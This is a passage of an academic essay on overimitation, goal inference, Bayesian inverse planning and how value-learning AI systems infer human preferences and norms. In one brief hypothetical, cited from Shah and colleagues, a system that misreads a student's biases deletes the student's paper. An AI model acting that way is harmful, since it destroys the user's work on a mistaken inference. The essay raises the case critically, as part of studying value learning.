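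The study also had no group of dogs that had practised with the boxes but seen no demonstration. Caregivers had recently coaxed the experienced dogs into those boxes, so the dogs might have gone back to them anyway.

If further work confirms that dogs copy for social reasons, people will not be the only animals that copy steps they know to be useless. Dogs are distant relatives of ours, bred to live with people, so they could have acquired this behavior separately, and the bonobo evidence would still point to a change in the human line. But since dogs have no rituals to hand down, a wish to join in with a familiar companion would be enough to produce this kind of copying, whether or not it contributes to culture.

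## When the movement itself is the goal

A dog that steps into a useless box may only want to join in with its caregiver. A person watching an unnecessary action can also ask what the demonstrator was trying to do. The demonstrator may simply have wanted to perform the action. For example, someone who slides left, slides right and jumps may be dancing, in which case those movements are her goal.

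Schachner and Carey (2013), in *Reasoning about 'irrational' actions*, describe a movement-based goal, in which a person wants some aspect of the movement itself. This could be an exact sequence or just moving around. They contrast it with an external goal, such as reaching a place or getting hold of an object, which a person can pursue with any movements that work.

Earlier research on how infants understand actions had mostly left out goals that consist of the movement itself. In an experiment by Amanda Woodward, infants watched a hand reach for one of two toys, and then the toys changed places. Woodward took infants to understand the goal if they expected the hand to reach for the same toy, but not if they expected it to repeat the same movement.

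### Sorting balls or just moving

Schachner and Carey showed 128 American adults an animated character called Tim. He jumped, slid left, tilted and came back to the middle, then did the same to the right and once more to the left. For 26 viewers, the scene included coloured balls above Tim and a box on each side, so he seemed to be putting each ball into the box of the same colour. The other 102 saw him make the same movements in an empty space.

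Everyone said that Tim was moving on purpose. When asked what he intended, all 26 viewers who saw the balls said he was sorting them. Of the 102 who saw the empty space, 50 said he intended the movements themselves, such as jumping up and down and moving from side to side. Another 33 suggested an external goal, such as catching something out of sight, and a few said he was dancing, exercising or performing a ritual.

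The viewers then saw a longer film in which Tim made one more move, and said whether they had expected it. Going right would continue the pattern, but the last ball was yellow and the yellow box was on the left. Two of the 26 viewers who saw the balls gave an answer that fitted the pattern, compared with 36 of the 43 who saw the empty space and named only a movement-based goal. Of those who saw the empty space but named an external goal, 15 of 26 gave such an answer, which is close to chance.

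Viewers of the same film therefore made different predictions depending on the goal they had named. Schachner and Carey take this as evidence that the named goal guided the prediction. But the viewers interpreted the film for themselves, and someone who happened to notice the pattern might be more likely both to describe the movements and to expect more of them.

### The sleeping figure

Viewers who had no idea what Tim wanted might also have described his movements just to give an answer. To check this, Schachner and Carey showed 62 new viewers either the film with the empty space or one in which Tim was asleep while a mechanical device pushed him along the same path. Of the 30 viewers analyzed from the first group, 14 named a movement-based goal. None of the 30 who saw him asleep did, and 27 of them said he intended to sleep.

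They also asked viewers what Tim was keeping secret, which nobody could tell from the film. No viewer said the movements were his secret, and 42 of 60 said they didn't know or that there was no secret. This is a weak check, because movements that everyone can see are an unlikely secret. The viewers' predictions are better evidence. In this experiment, 12 of the 14 viewers who named a movement-based goal expected the pattern to continue. In the first experiment, only five of the 11 viewers who named no goal or gave an unclear answer expected it to continue.

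### Hopping to and from a box

The third experiment tested what makes people see the movement as the goal. Tim held a star and stood some way from a box with a star on it. In the simplest film, he jumped twice towards the box and stopped. In the others, he then jumped away from it, and in some cases towards it again, for a total of up to five sets of jumps. The table shows how many of the 30 viewers in each group named each kind of goal.

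| Tim's jumps | Movement-based goal | External goal |
|---|---|---|
| Towards | 0 | 28 |
| Towards, away | 10 | 12 |
| Towards, away, towards | 12 | 15 |
| Towards, away, towards, away | 13 | 16 |
| Towards, away, towards, away, towards | 10 | 14 |

Every film showed the same objects, so a lack of anything else to look at can't explain the difference. The amount of movement or repetition can't explain it either, since the figures didn't rise steadily with more jumps. In the second and fourth films, Tim ended where he began, which resembles the cue to convention that Watson-Jones and colleagues used with their silver box. Viewers of those films didn't name movement-based goals more often than viewers of the third and fifth, though with 30 viewers per film, the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

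Schachner and Carey conclude that viewers see the movement as the goal when an action looks deliberate but is not an efficient way to reach any plausible external goal. But even after Tim started jumping away from the box, viewers named external goals at least as often as movement-based ones in every film. Some viewers kept the external goal by adding a state of mind, suggesting that Tim was hesitating, scared of the box or teasing it.

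### Why external goals come first

Schachner and Carey explain this order of preference through inverse planning, in which an observer infers a goal by asking which goal would make the actions a sensible plan. Because every possible movement fits some movement-based goal, such goals are weaker explanations as a class.

They illustrate the principle with a computer that outputs either only even numbers or only powers of two, and then produces 16 and 64. Both rules allow these numbers. But suppose the computer picks at random from the numbers from 2 to 100 that fit its rule. Fifty are even and six are powers of two, so the chance of getting 16 and then 64 is 1 in 2,500 under the first rule and 1 in 36 under the second. If the two rules seemed equally likely beforehand, the second is now about 69 times as likely as the first.

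The same reasoning applies to Tim's jumps. If he wants to reach the box, he should jump towards it, as he does in the first film. If he only wants to move, he could do almost anything, so jumping straight towards the box would be a coincidence. Once he jumps away again, the external goal no longer predicts what he does, and the movement-based goal becomes a better explanation. Schachner and Carey didn't fit a mathematical model to their viewers' answers, so their results are consistent with this reasoning but don't show that people reason this way.

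An observer who reasons like this will overlook movement-based goals whenever the movement is also useful. For example, a woman who cycles to work because she loves cycling may take the quickest route, and a passer-by would have no reason to think she wanted anything except to get there.

In *Goal Ascription for the A-rational*, Clarke doubts that people identify all goals by this kind of reasoning, because they identify some too quickly for it. Three-month-old infants seem to adjust their posture within about a tenth of a second of a caregiver starting to pick them up, and experienced tennis players react to a serve almost as fast. Tim's viewers had time to think, so this objection doesn't affect their answers. But someone who has seen a lot of dancing may recognise it at sight, without first ruling out that the dancer wants something on the other side of the room.

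### Copying the demonstrator's goal

Schachner and Carey propose that some overimitation is ordinary emulation of an unusual goal. If a child thinks the adult wanted to tap the box, she can copy that goal only by tapping it too. Since the adult also takes out a prize, the child may see two goals, tapping the box and opening it. Schachner and Carey accept that mistaken causal beliefs may explain other cases.

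The proposal implies that adults should overimitate too, and they do. It also implies that people should copy movements more exactly when no external goal explains them. Schachner and Carey cite experiments in which an adult grasped one of her ears. Children grasped the ear on the same side, but they often used the other hand. When she reached almost as far and grasped the air beside her ear, they more often copied the exact movement. Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2018) describe a similar result with an adult who touched a table. Children and adults copied the choice of hand more faithfully when the table was bare than when it had dots to aim for.

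March, Rigby Dames and colleagues (2020), in *The role of context in "overimitation"*, tested the proposal in three experiments with children aged 2 to 5. In the first, 30 children copied actions without a goal more precisely than actions with an external goal. In the second, with 58 children, the difference also appeared when the actions reached an external goal but in a clearly inefficient way. In the third, which controlled for the number of actions and objects, 36 children copied identical actions more precisely when the actions looked less efficient.

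The third result is the most important because the movements stayed the same and only their apparent usefulness changed. But it doesn't show that the children thought the adult wanted to perform the movements. *The direct perception hypothesis* argues that seeing the intention behind an action makes it harder to copy the action exactly. On that view, a child who can't see the point of a gesture attends only to the gesture, and copies it closely without deciding what the adult wanted.

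Other findings fit the proposal badly. Most of the children tested by Lyons and colleagues changed the adult's awkward grip on the useless basket, which they should have kept if they had thought his goal was to make particular hand movements. They matched his manner 75% to 94% of the time overall, but tended to drop it when it made the job harder.

Turning a basket changes something in the world, so it fits Schachner and Carey's definition of an external goal. They could reply that a movement-based goal need only include some aspect of what the person did, such as turning the basket, but it would be clearer to say that the children copied a pointless result and cared less about the movements that produced it.

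Movements of the body alone should be the easiest to see as goals in themselves, but children mostly left out the pressed fists in the silver-box experiment and copied clapping less than pushing a lever. *Carry-over effects of tool functionality and previous unsuccessfulness increase overimitation in children* found more copying when one tool was used for both steps. This also fits the proposal poorly, because using the same tool should make the useless step look more like an attempt to get the prize and less like something done for its own sake.

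The proposal also doesn't explain why a child would adopt the goal. When she emulates an adult who takes a sticker out of a box, she usually wants a sticker herself. Learning that the adult wants to tap a box gives her no reason to want to tap one. The movement-based goal specifies what to copy, but she also needs a motive from one of the earlier accounts. Perhaps tapping looks fun, she wants to be like the adult, or she thinks this is how people play the game.

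### Frazer and Wittgenstein on magic

Scholars of religion argued about the purpose of useless-looking actions long before psychologists used puzzle boxes to study overimitation. In *The Golden Bough*, first published in 1890, James Frazer argued that magic rests on mistakes about cause and effect. Someone who pierces an image of his enemy assumes that like produces like, so harming the image will harm the man. Someone who casts a spell on a lock of hair assumes that things once in contact go on affecting each other. Frazer thought that such people, like scientists, believed nature follows fixed laws, but were mistaken about what those laws are. They failed to notice, he thought, because the rain or spring that a rite was meant to bring always came eventually.

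In *The Mythology in our Language*, his remarks on Frazer (written in 1931 and published posthumously in 1967), Ludwig Wittgenstein compares magical rites with kissing a picture of someone we love. We don't expect the kiss to affect the person in the picture. Wittgenstein first suggests that the kiss aims at satisfaction, then corrects himself and says that it aims at nothing. In his view, we behave this way and feel satisfied afterwards.

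Wittgenstein adds that only an opinion can be mistaken, and that religious symbols don't rest on opinions. He points out that the man who stabs his enemy's picture also builds his hut out of real wood and carves his arrows with skill. People hold rites for the dawn when the sun is about to rise, but at night they simply light lamps. They ask a rain king for rain when the rainy season is due, and Wittgenstein argues that people who really believed they could control the rain would ask for it in the dry season.

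Frazer's defenders have good replies to most of this. A man who can carve an arrow may have no way to reach his enemy, so he could make the arrow by practical means and use magic against the enemy, expecting both to work. A patient who takes antibiotics may also pray to get better. The timing of the rain ceremony proves little, since farmers spread fertiliser only in the growing season and still believe it helps. Some people clearly did hold opinions about their rites, as Hong's Chinese officials did when they compared methods of making rain.

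The kiss is still a good counterexample to any claim that useless-looking actions must rest on false beliefs. Frazer could answer that the kisser is using a technique to comfort herself. But then anything equally comforting should do as well, and someone who offered her a sedative instead would have misunderstood what she was doing. However, Wittgenstein's readers already know that they expect no effect from such a kiss, and we can't assume the same of people performing a rain ceremony. He went further and wrote that all rites are like hitting the ground with a stick in anger. Hong's evidence counts against this claim, which is as sweeping as Frazer's theory.

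Automatic causal encoding has the same form as Frazer's explanation of ritual, since both trace a useless action to a false belief about cause and effect. According to *Remarks on Wittgenstein's Remarks on Frazer*, anthropologists find it embarrassing that a philosopher as great as Wittgenstein spent time on ideas as plainly wrong as Frazer's. But defenders of automatic causal encoding can at least test for the false belief by changing the box, as Lyons and colleagues did with the Igloo.

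Wittgenstein's second thought, that the kiss aims at nothing, also raises a problem for Schachner and Carey, who assume that a deliberate action has a goal and that if no external goal fits, the movement must be the goal. Pacherie's *Emotion and Action* (2002) discusses actions that don't seem to come from any wish for a result. A person thinking about a philosophical problem may get up and pace the room without having decided to. A well-drilled soldier may click his heels at a command even though he would like to start a mutiny. An observer who assumed there was a goal would conclude that the soldier wanted to click his heels.

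### Four meanings of "for its own sake"

Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy connect overimitation with the sociologist Max Weber's distinction between instrumental rationality, in which an action is a means to an end, and value rationality, in which it is an end in itself. They point to dance and sport, where fine movements often serve no further purpose. But people who do something "for its own sake" may do it because they enjoy it, because it is part of a larger activity, because it expresses something, or because they think they have to. The table gives rough ways to tell these reasons apart.

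| Why she performs the step | When she would leave it out | What could replace it | Whether she minds if others leave it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| She enjoys it | When it stops being fun | Something else she enjoys | No |
| It is part of the activity | When she is doing something else | Nothing, unless the activity changes | Only if they say they are doing the activity |
| It expresses something | When she has nothing to express | A gesture with the same meaning | Only if leaving it out sends a message |
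| It is required | When the rule doesn't apply | Whatever the rule allows | Yes, if the rule applies to them |

All four reasons can apply to a dance. A man dancing alone in his kitchen probably enjoys it. A ballerina with sore feet may not enjoy a particular step but performs it because it belongs to the choreography. Wedding guests may dance to show they are happy for the couple, while a reluctant uncle joins in because his family expects it. Someone who watched only their movements might not be able to tell why each person was dancing.

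People shake hands mostly to express goodwill or respect, and few enjoy the movement itself. When the Covid-19 pandemic made touching hands risky, many people bumped elbows instead. Custom also requires a handshake on some occasions, so a person who ignores an outstretched hand can offend even while smiling. When two traders shake hands on a deal, the handshake may also be part of making the agreement.

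Muslims wash before their daily prayers mainly because their religion requires it. They may have to wash even if their hands are already clean, and if there is no water they can use clean earth, an odd choice for someone who only wanted to remove dirt. The washing may also express humility and feel pleasant on a hot day. Whether it is part of the prayer or a condition for it depends on where one takes the prayer to begin. An onlooker who reasoned like Tim's viewers could easily miss all this, because washing removes dirt and hygiene would seem to explain it.

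A child who taps a puzzle box could have any of the four reasons, and she could also be mistaken about how the box works. She may enjoy tapping. *The direct perception hypothesis* describes a 3-year-old who twisted a useless pin 161 times after a demonstration, which is hard to explain as an efficient attempt to get a prize. The child with the box may also tap to show the adult that they are alike, in which case another way of showing it should work just as well. Or she may think the tap is required, and so object if a puppet leaves it out.

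The experiments on "daxing" help to separate these reasons. Children performed the useless action much more often when asked to dax than when asked to find a puzzle piece. If they had mainly enjoyed the action, or thought a rule required it whenever anyone opened a cup, they should have performed it about as often in both cases. The pattern best fits children seeing the action as part of daxing, though deference to the adult could also produce it. A child who sees the action as part of daxing doesn't want to perform it at other times, and would lose nothing if her next game left it out.

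## Telling a failed step from a valued end

An adult can often predict what a child will do with a puzzle box without knowing why she taps it, but has to know why to help her. If she taps because she thinks it opens the box, she would probably like to know that it doesn't. If tapping is part of her game, an adult who opens the box for her spoils the game.

Computer scientists face the same problem with value learners, systems that infer what people want from their behaviour. Many of these systems use inverse reinforcement learning, which searches for the preferences that best explain someone's choices. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe how researchers used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The routes recommended using these estimates were 16 to 24% better.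 Suppose a driver leaves the fast road and takes the coastal one. The system should offer her the coastal road again if she took it for the view, but not if she missed her turning.

People infer preferences too, and use them to decide whom to copy. Taylor-Davies, Droop and Lucas (2023), in *Selective imitation on the basis of reward function similarity*, asked 150 adults to collect coloured gems on a grid after watching simulated players who valued the gems differently. When participants couldn't see where the gems were, 63 of 72 followed the player whose preferences matched their own. Most kept following that player when all the gems were new and of unknown value. But the simulated players always took the best route for their own scores, so participants never had to ask whether a player had gone the wrong way, as people watching real people often must.

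### Inverse planning

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, give a formula for the kind of reasoning that Schachner and Carey used to explain why viewers prefer external goals:

P(Goal | Actions, Environment) ∝ P(Actions | Goal, Environment) × P(Goal | Environment)

This is the updating rule that Buchsbaum and colleagues used for the musical toy, applied to goals. The first term on the right, the likelihood, is how probable a person's actions would be if she had that goal. The last term, the prior, is how probable the goal was before she acted. The observer multiplies the two for each possible goal, then divides by the sum of these products so that the probabilities add up to 1.

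To calculate the likelihood, Baker and colleagues assume that people plan. Each move carries a small penalty until the person reaches her goal, so good plans are short. She chooses plans with a lower total penalty more often, though she doesn't always choose the best one. The parameter β sets how strongly she prefers better plans. She almost always takes the shortest route when β is high, and wanders when it is low.

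Suppose Ana opens the same jar of jam every morning and taps the lid before unscrewing it. If tapping and unscrewing each take one unit of effort, the chance that she taps first through random error is 1 / (1 + e^β). With β = 2, one of the values that best fitted people's judgements in the first experiment by Baker and colleagues, this is about 12%. The chance that she makes this error ten mornings in a row is less than one in a billion. A regular habit is therefore very unlikely to be a series of random slips, but it could still be a mistake, because a false belief about the lid would make her tap every time.

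The prior determines which goals the observer can infer. Baker and colleagues imagine a woman who is walking down a street, stops, and runs back the other way. An observer who allows only a single fixed goal has to treat the turn as noise. If goals can change, she may have changed her mind. If goals can have subgoals, she may have gone to post a letter before continuing. They built a model for each possibility and compared it with the judgements of 16 people who watched animated figures move through mazes. The model with changing goals fitted those judgements best.

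Ana's tap could be a subgoal on the way to the jam, but that wouldn't explain why she has that subgoal. The models also assume that people know their surroundings, so they can't represent false beliefs. Baker and colleagues sketch a broader version that includes beliefs, which an observer would need to conclude that Ana is wrong about the lid.

### A tempting argument

An observer who sees Ana tap the lid might reason like this:

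1. People act efficiently to reach their goals.
2. Tapping does nothing to open the jar.
3. So Ana has either made an error or wants to tap for its own sake.

A final end is something a person wants for its own sake, and an instrumental step is something she wants only for what it leads to. The conclusion is therefore that a useless step must be either a failed instrumental step or a final end.

The first premise is a standard assumption in psychology, but the careful version is weaker. Liu and Spelke (2016) describe it as the assumption that people maximise rewards and minimise costs given their beliefs about the world. In *Beyond rationality*, Ongchoco and Jara-Ettinger propose that observers judge each person against her own usual standard of efficiency, since mood and personal habits affect how people move. If someone dawdles over everything, we have little reason to look for a special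 purpose when she dawdles over a jar.

The second premise depends on what the observer knows. Tapping the edge of a stuck lid can break the seal, so Ana may know something about jars that the observer doesn't. The tap may also serve a different goal. If the sound brings the cat into the kitchen for breakfast, tapping is an efficient way to call the cat.

Even if both premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose Ana works in a jam factory where the supervisor expects everyone to tap each lid. She knows tapping does nothing and doesn't care about it, but she taps because she wants to keep her job. She hasn't made an error, and tapping isn't a final end for her. She might also tap at home to make her grandson laugh, in which case she would stop when he left the room.

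The argument wrongly assumes that an action that does nothing to open the jar does nothing for any of her goals. Social goals are easy to miss because they involve people whom the observer may not be watching. Inverse planning can include these goals. *Help or Hinder* (Ullman, Baker and colleagues, 2009) extended the method to situations with several people, so that an observer can infer that one person is trying to help or hinder another. But he can only infer this if he includes that goal among the possibilities he considers.

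Errors and final ends can also overlap. Sylvia's way of cooking ham began as a practical step for her mother, and Sylvia might have come to love it as a family custom. Someone might also value a custom because of a false belief, such as that her great-grandmother invented it, and lose interest in it after learning that it came from an advertisement.

### Working through the jar example

If the lid isn't stuck and there is no cat, the observer considers three explanations for Ana's tapping. She may mistakenly think that it helps, follow a norm that people should tap before opening a jar, or value tapping in itself. He starts with illustrative probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, respectively. He then tells Ana that tapping does nothing, and she still taps. Later she objects when her brother opens a jar without tapping.

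| | Mistake | Norm | Valued in itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability at the start | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Chance that she still taps after he tells her | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Probability after she still taps | 0.11 | 0.51 | 0.38 |
| Chance that she objects when her brother skips it | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Probability after she objects | 0.07 | 0.85 | 0.08 |

Each entry in the third row is the product of the two above it (0.05, 0.24 and 0.18) divided by the sum of those products, 0.47. The last row repeats the calculation with the chances of objecting. Her persistence makes a mistake unlikely but does little to distinguish the other two explanations. Her objection is more useful for that, because people who simply enjoy tapping have little reason to mind what others do.

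Now suppose the observer never thought of the norm. He starts with probabilities of 0.71 for a mistake and 0.29 for valuing the tap, which keeps their original ratio. After she persists, his probability that she values the tap rises to 0.78. After she objects, it falls to 0.55 and the probability of a mistake rises to 0.45. Her objection is the best evidence for a norm, but he takes it as evidence of a mistake because someone with a false belief is more likely to object than someone who enjoys tapping.

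His final figures can't show him that an explanation is missing, because they add up to 1 whether or not the true explanation is among them. He could notice the problem by checking how well his explanations predicted what he saw. With all three explanations, the chance of both Ana's persistence and her objection was 22.5%, compared with 4.7% without the norm. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026) describes a similar problem in research on travel, where a model that leaves out relevant factors can mistake the effects of people's beliefs and constraints for preferences. In Ana's case, the effect of the norm is mistaken for enjoyment. Including the norm isn't always enough, since language models in *Reading the Room* (2026) still overimitated when they had described a community's norm more accurately.

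The answer also depends on the likelihoods. If Ana still taps because she doesn't believe the observer, she may well correct her brother too, so 0.3 could be too low a chance of her correcting him if she is mistaken. Raising it to 0.7 gives a final probability of 0.14 for a mistake and 0.78 for the norm. The observer might also be wrong about jars. If he moves 0.1 of his starting probability from "mistake" to "tapping works", and gives someone who knows that tapping works a 0.9 chance of persisting and a 0.5 chance of objecting, the probability that tapping works rises to 0.17. The norm is still the most probable explanation in both cases.

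People seem to reason in a similar way. In *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, Tan and Ong (2019) asked 200 Americans about a customer, Bailey, who could return a tray after a meal or leave it on the table. Participants thought a norm of returning trays was less likely if Bailey left the tray, and more likely again if another customer, Casey, asked Bailey to return it. They also judged that a norm would affect what Bailey did whether or not Bailey wanted to return the tray.

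Tan and Ong compared these judgements with several models. In the tray story, models that included both desires and norms correlated with people's judgements at 0.94 to 0.98, but a model with only desires also reached 0.94. The models differed more in a second story, about littering, where those with both had correlations of 0.83 to 0.93, compared with 0.77 for desires alone and 0.46 for norms alone. The participants presumably knew both norms already, so the study is better evidence of how people adjust their confidence in a familiar norm than of how they discover a strange one.

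### Observations that help

The observer can learn more by watching what happens when something changes. The table adds the possibility that Ana taps for someone watching, such as her grandson.

| What changes | Mistake | Norm | Valued in itself | For someone watching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone shows her that tapping does nothing | She stops | She continues | She continues | She continues |
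| Tapping becomes costly | She continues while the jam seems worth it | She continues while breaking the norm seems worse | She taps less as the cost rises | She continues while pleasing him seems worth it |
| Nobody is there | She continues | She probably continues | She continues | She stops |
| Someone else skips the tap | She may offer advice | She objects | She doesn't mind | She doesn't mind |
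| She has opened the jar without tapping | She stops | She continues | She continues | She continues |

The most direct way to test whether a step is a mistake is to tell the person that it is unnecessary, but her response can mislead. She may trust her own experience more than a stranger, or agree and then repeat the step out of habit. The test can also be cruel. A widow who lays a place for her husband at dinner may have forgotten that he is dead, or she may be remembering him. Telling her that he won't be coming would help settle which is true, but a decent observer would look for another way.

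How much a person gives up to do something shows how much they want to do it, but often not why. Someone who thinks an untapped jar might explode will give up more to tap it than someone who likes the sound. Children gave up stickers to lay out useless patterns, but this did not show what the patterns meant to them. A better test is to give Ana the jam in an open bowl. She loses nothing if she only wanted the jam, but she may miss tapping if she values it, though people also miss familiar routines they never cared much about.

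Observing someone without an audience is hard because the observer is an audience. Ana may behave differently if she knows that a machine in her kitchen is learning from her. If she stops tapping when she is alone, she was probably doing it for someone else's benefit or out of fear of disapproval. If she continues, we learn less, because she may still believe that God is watching or imagine what her mother would say.

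An observer can learn more from what people say when they protest than from the protest itself. "You'll break the lid" suggests a belief about jars, while "that's not how we do it" suggests a norm. Silence is weak evidence, since many people who care about a norm are too polite to correct a stranger.

Success without a step is good evidence that the step is unnecessary only when the step is supposed to matter every time. A driver who once forgot her seat belt and got home safely has no reason to stop wearing it. Cassava processing is a more serious case, because the harm from a skipped step can take years to appear.

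The observer should also ask whether the person is still learning. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) examines people whose average loss from choosing badly shrinks towards zero as they learn. In general, an observer can work out which action such a learner prefers in each situation but not how her other options compare. Inferring more requires further assumptions about how she learns. What Ana does on her first few mornings with a new kind of jar is weak evidence of what she values, because she may be trying things out.

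### Whether behaviour can ever settle it

All these tests assume that the observer roughly knows how people think. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that he can't learn this from behaviour alone, however much of it he sees. They divide a person into a reward function, which records how much she wants each thing, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and contains all her biases. The observer sees only the actions, and these are compatible with any reward function, because the planner could be one that ignores what she wants and always does what she was observed to do.

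The usual way to choose between explanations that fit equally well is to prefer the simplest, a principle called Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function together. They find three absurd explanations that are about as simple as any explanation could be. For Ana, these are:

- She wants nothing and carries out her routine anyway.
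- She wants to do exactly what she does at each moment, including dropping the spoon.
- She hates everything she does and always picks the action that she hates most.

These explanations are simple because they contain little beyond the information needed to reproduce her behaviour, which any complete explanation must include. An observer who is too ready to see final ends will also arrive at the second explanation, since he can never find a mistake.

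The observer could also reverse both parts of the sensible explanation and suppose that Ana wants the jar to stay shut and always does the opposite of what would achieve this. This explanation is about as simple as the sensible one and fits equally well, but a helper who accepted it would hide the jam.

Watching Ana in more situations doesn't solve the problem. If she were perfectly rational, her choices in each new situation would rule out some reward functions and remove most of the ambiguity. But if her planner can be irrational in any way at all, any reward function can still be paired with a planner that fits her choices. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs "normative assumptions", which are assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly sensible behaviour, not about social norms. People often agree about when someone else has made a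 mistake, so they must already share such assumptions.

The claim that the sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones is weaker than the rest of this argument, because it is a conjecture that Armstrong and Mindermann support only with informal reasons. Similar reasoning would count against physics. A single law listing everything that has ever happened would explain it all, but physicists do well by looking for simple laws. Perhaps the sensible account of Ana is also the shortest way to generate her behaviour, but this wouldn't rule out the reversed explanation, which is about as short.

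One reply is to get around the proof by adding modest assumptions. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. They also assumed either that she is fairly good at getting what she wants or that the observer already knows what she wants in some of the tasks. They then trained a neural network to learn the biases of simulated agents moving around a grid, some short-sighted and others overconfident. Learning the bias could work better than assuming the wrong one, but the network's inaccuracy outweighed this gain.

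Biases can even help an observer infer what someone wants. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example with two prizes near a hole. A rational person would avoid the hole whichever prize she preferred, so her choice wouldn't reveal her preference. An optimist would risk the hole and head for the prize she likes more. Similarly, if Ana taps because she wrongly thinks tapping opens the jar, her tapping shows that she wants it open. But to learn anything from these actions, the observer must already know that the person is optimistic or mistaken.

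Armstrong and Mindermann suggest examining the person's reasoning. Alice is playing poker against Bob, who has been betting confidently, and she holds a hand that only one very unlikely hand can beat. She calls. She may want to win money and think the odds favour her, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think his confidence means he has the better hand. These opposite goals lead to the same action, but we could tell them apart if we could see whether she was calculating odds or judging Bob's manner. This would work for a computer program with labelled parts if we knew that the labels meant what they appeared to mean, but we have no such labels for a human brain.

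Asking is usually easier. In principle the argument still applies, because Ana's answer is also behaviour, and the observer has to assume that she knows her own reasons and is being honest. That assumption is reasonable for jam but less safe for old customs, for which people may make up reasons afterwards.

### The cost of each mistake

Since the observer can't be certain, it matters how bad each error would be. A helper that takes a valued practice for a mistake may remove it. It might clear away the widow's second plate, or offer hand sanitiser to a man who is washing before prayer. The opposite error may preserve something that people would gladly drop. Putting babies to sleep on their fronts raises the risk of sudden death, but many parents in the later twentieth century did it because they thought it was safer. Most of them cared about their babies' safety, not the position, so a helper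 that protected the practice as a custom would have done terrible harm.

Shah and colleagues give a milder example. A student starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. If a system assumes that the student overvalues immediate pleasures, it may conclude that the student enjoys the late nights of writing. It could then delete the paper so that the student can enjoy writing it again.

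Suppose a helper is deciding whether to remove Ana's tap by keeping the jam in an open bowl. It should do so only if the probability that the tap is a mistake, times the harm of leaving the mistake in place, is greater than the probability that she has another reason for it, times the harm of removing it. At the start, when the probability of a mistake was 0.5, the helper should have removed the tap if leaving a mistake would do more harm than removing a tap she had a reason for. After she persisted, leaving a mistake would have to do more than about eight times as much harm, and after she objected, more than 14 times. That is very unlikely for a tap on a lid, which takes a second a day. For the babies, the harm was so great that even a small probability of a mistake would have justified speaking up.

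An observer can usually avoid the choice by speaking up. If the helper tells Ana that tapping does nothing, she can stop if she was mistaken and continue if she wasn't. The parents of those babies needed information, and most of them could be trusted to act on it. Removing a practice without telling anyone is more dangerous, partly because the practice may be hard to restore. People can't simply resume a ceremony that nobody remembers how to perform, but they can usually drop a mistaken practice later, though it may have done lasting damage by then.

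Keeping the visible action isn't always enough to preserve a practice. If Ana enjoyed tapping the lids herself, a machine that tapped every lid before handing her the jar would take away what she valued.

### What a norm-follower wants

In the jar example, the norm was by far the most likely explanation. But an observer who knows that Ana follows a norm still doesn't know what she wants. She may value the tap itself, following the rules, or belonging to the group that has them.

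A paper in *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) summarises the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account, in which people who follow a social norm prefer to do so on the condition that they expect others to follow it and believe that others think they ought to. On this account, Ana might not want to tap once she stopped expecting others to do so, and a value learner that recorded "Ana likes tapping jars" would have left out that condition.

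Oldenburg and Tan (2024) build this separation into simulated agents in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games*. Each agent's total reward is its own reward minus the expected cost of breaking the norms it believes in. An agent infers a norm when others repeatedly act against their apparent self-interest in the same way. The tap would fall under the cost of breaking norms, so it would stop mattering if Ana came to believe that no norm required it.

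But people's desires may not stay separate from the norms they follow. Tan and Ong's participants thought Bailey was more likely to want to return the tray if there was a norm of doing so. Someone who has tapped jars with her family for 40 years may have started because she had to and continued because she came to love it.

When a rule changes, an observer can learn whether people valued the action itself or following the rule. Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right in September 1967. Presumably very few Swedes missed the left side, because they valued driving on the same side as everyone else. In the same decade, the Catholic Church began replacing the Latin Mass with services in local languages. Most Catholics changed with the Church, but some kept attending the old Mass, and a few groups broke with Rome over it. For them, the form of the service mattered more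 than obeying the authorities. Even this evidence is ambiguous, since some of them would have said that they were obeying the true rule and that the Church had departed from it.

It is harder to tell whether someone values compliance or the group, because groups and their rules usually change together. Watching what someone does after moving away can help. If Ana settles among people who never tap jars and stops at once, she probably cared about fitting in with whoever was around her. If she keeps tapping, she may be loyal to the people she left, or she may think the rule applies everywhere. Expecting her new neighbours to tap would suggest the second, since loyalty to her family gives her no reason to expect it of strangers.

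The difference matters most when nobody wants the step. Each member of Ana's family might tap, and object when someone doesn't, only because they think the others expect it. An observer would see everyone tap, even when it was inconvenient, and correct anyone who didn't. This would be excellent evidence of a norm but no evidence that anyone would miss the tap. If Ana alone stopped tapping, she would only get into trouble with her family. She would need to know that the others would also be glad to stop, which she might learn if someone asked each of them in private.

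## How AI agents handle arbitrary rules

Even if everyone in Ana's family taps jars only because they think the others expect it, the custom could still be useful, because each tap shows the family that its members keep and enforce their rules. Some AI researchers have studied this possibility, since agents (programs that choose their own actions in pursuit of a goal) will meet many such rules when they work among people.

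### What a pointless rule can reveal

*Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) calls a rule "important" if following it brings other people a direct material benefit, and "silly" if it doesn't. A speed limit is important because it makes other people's journeys safer. A rule about covering one's head in public is silly in this sense, however much it means to the people who follow it.

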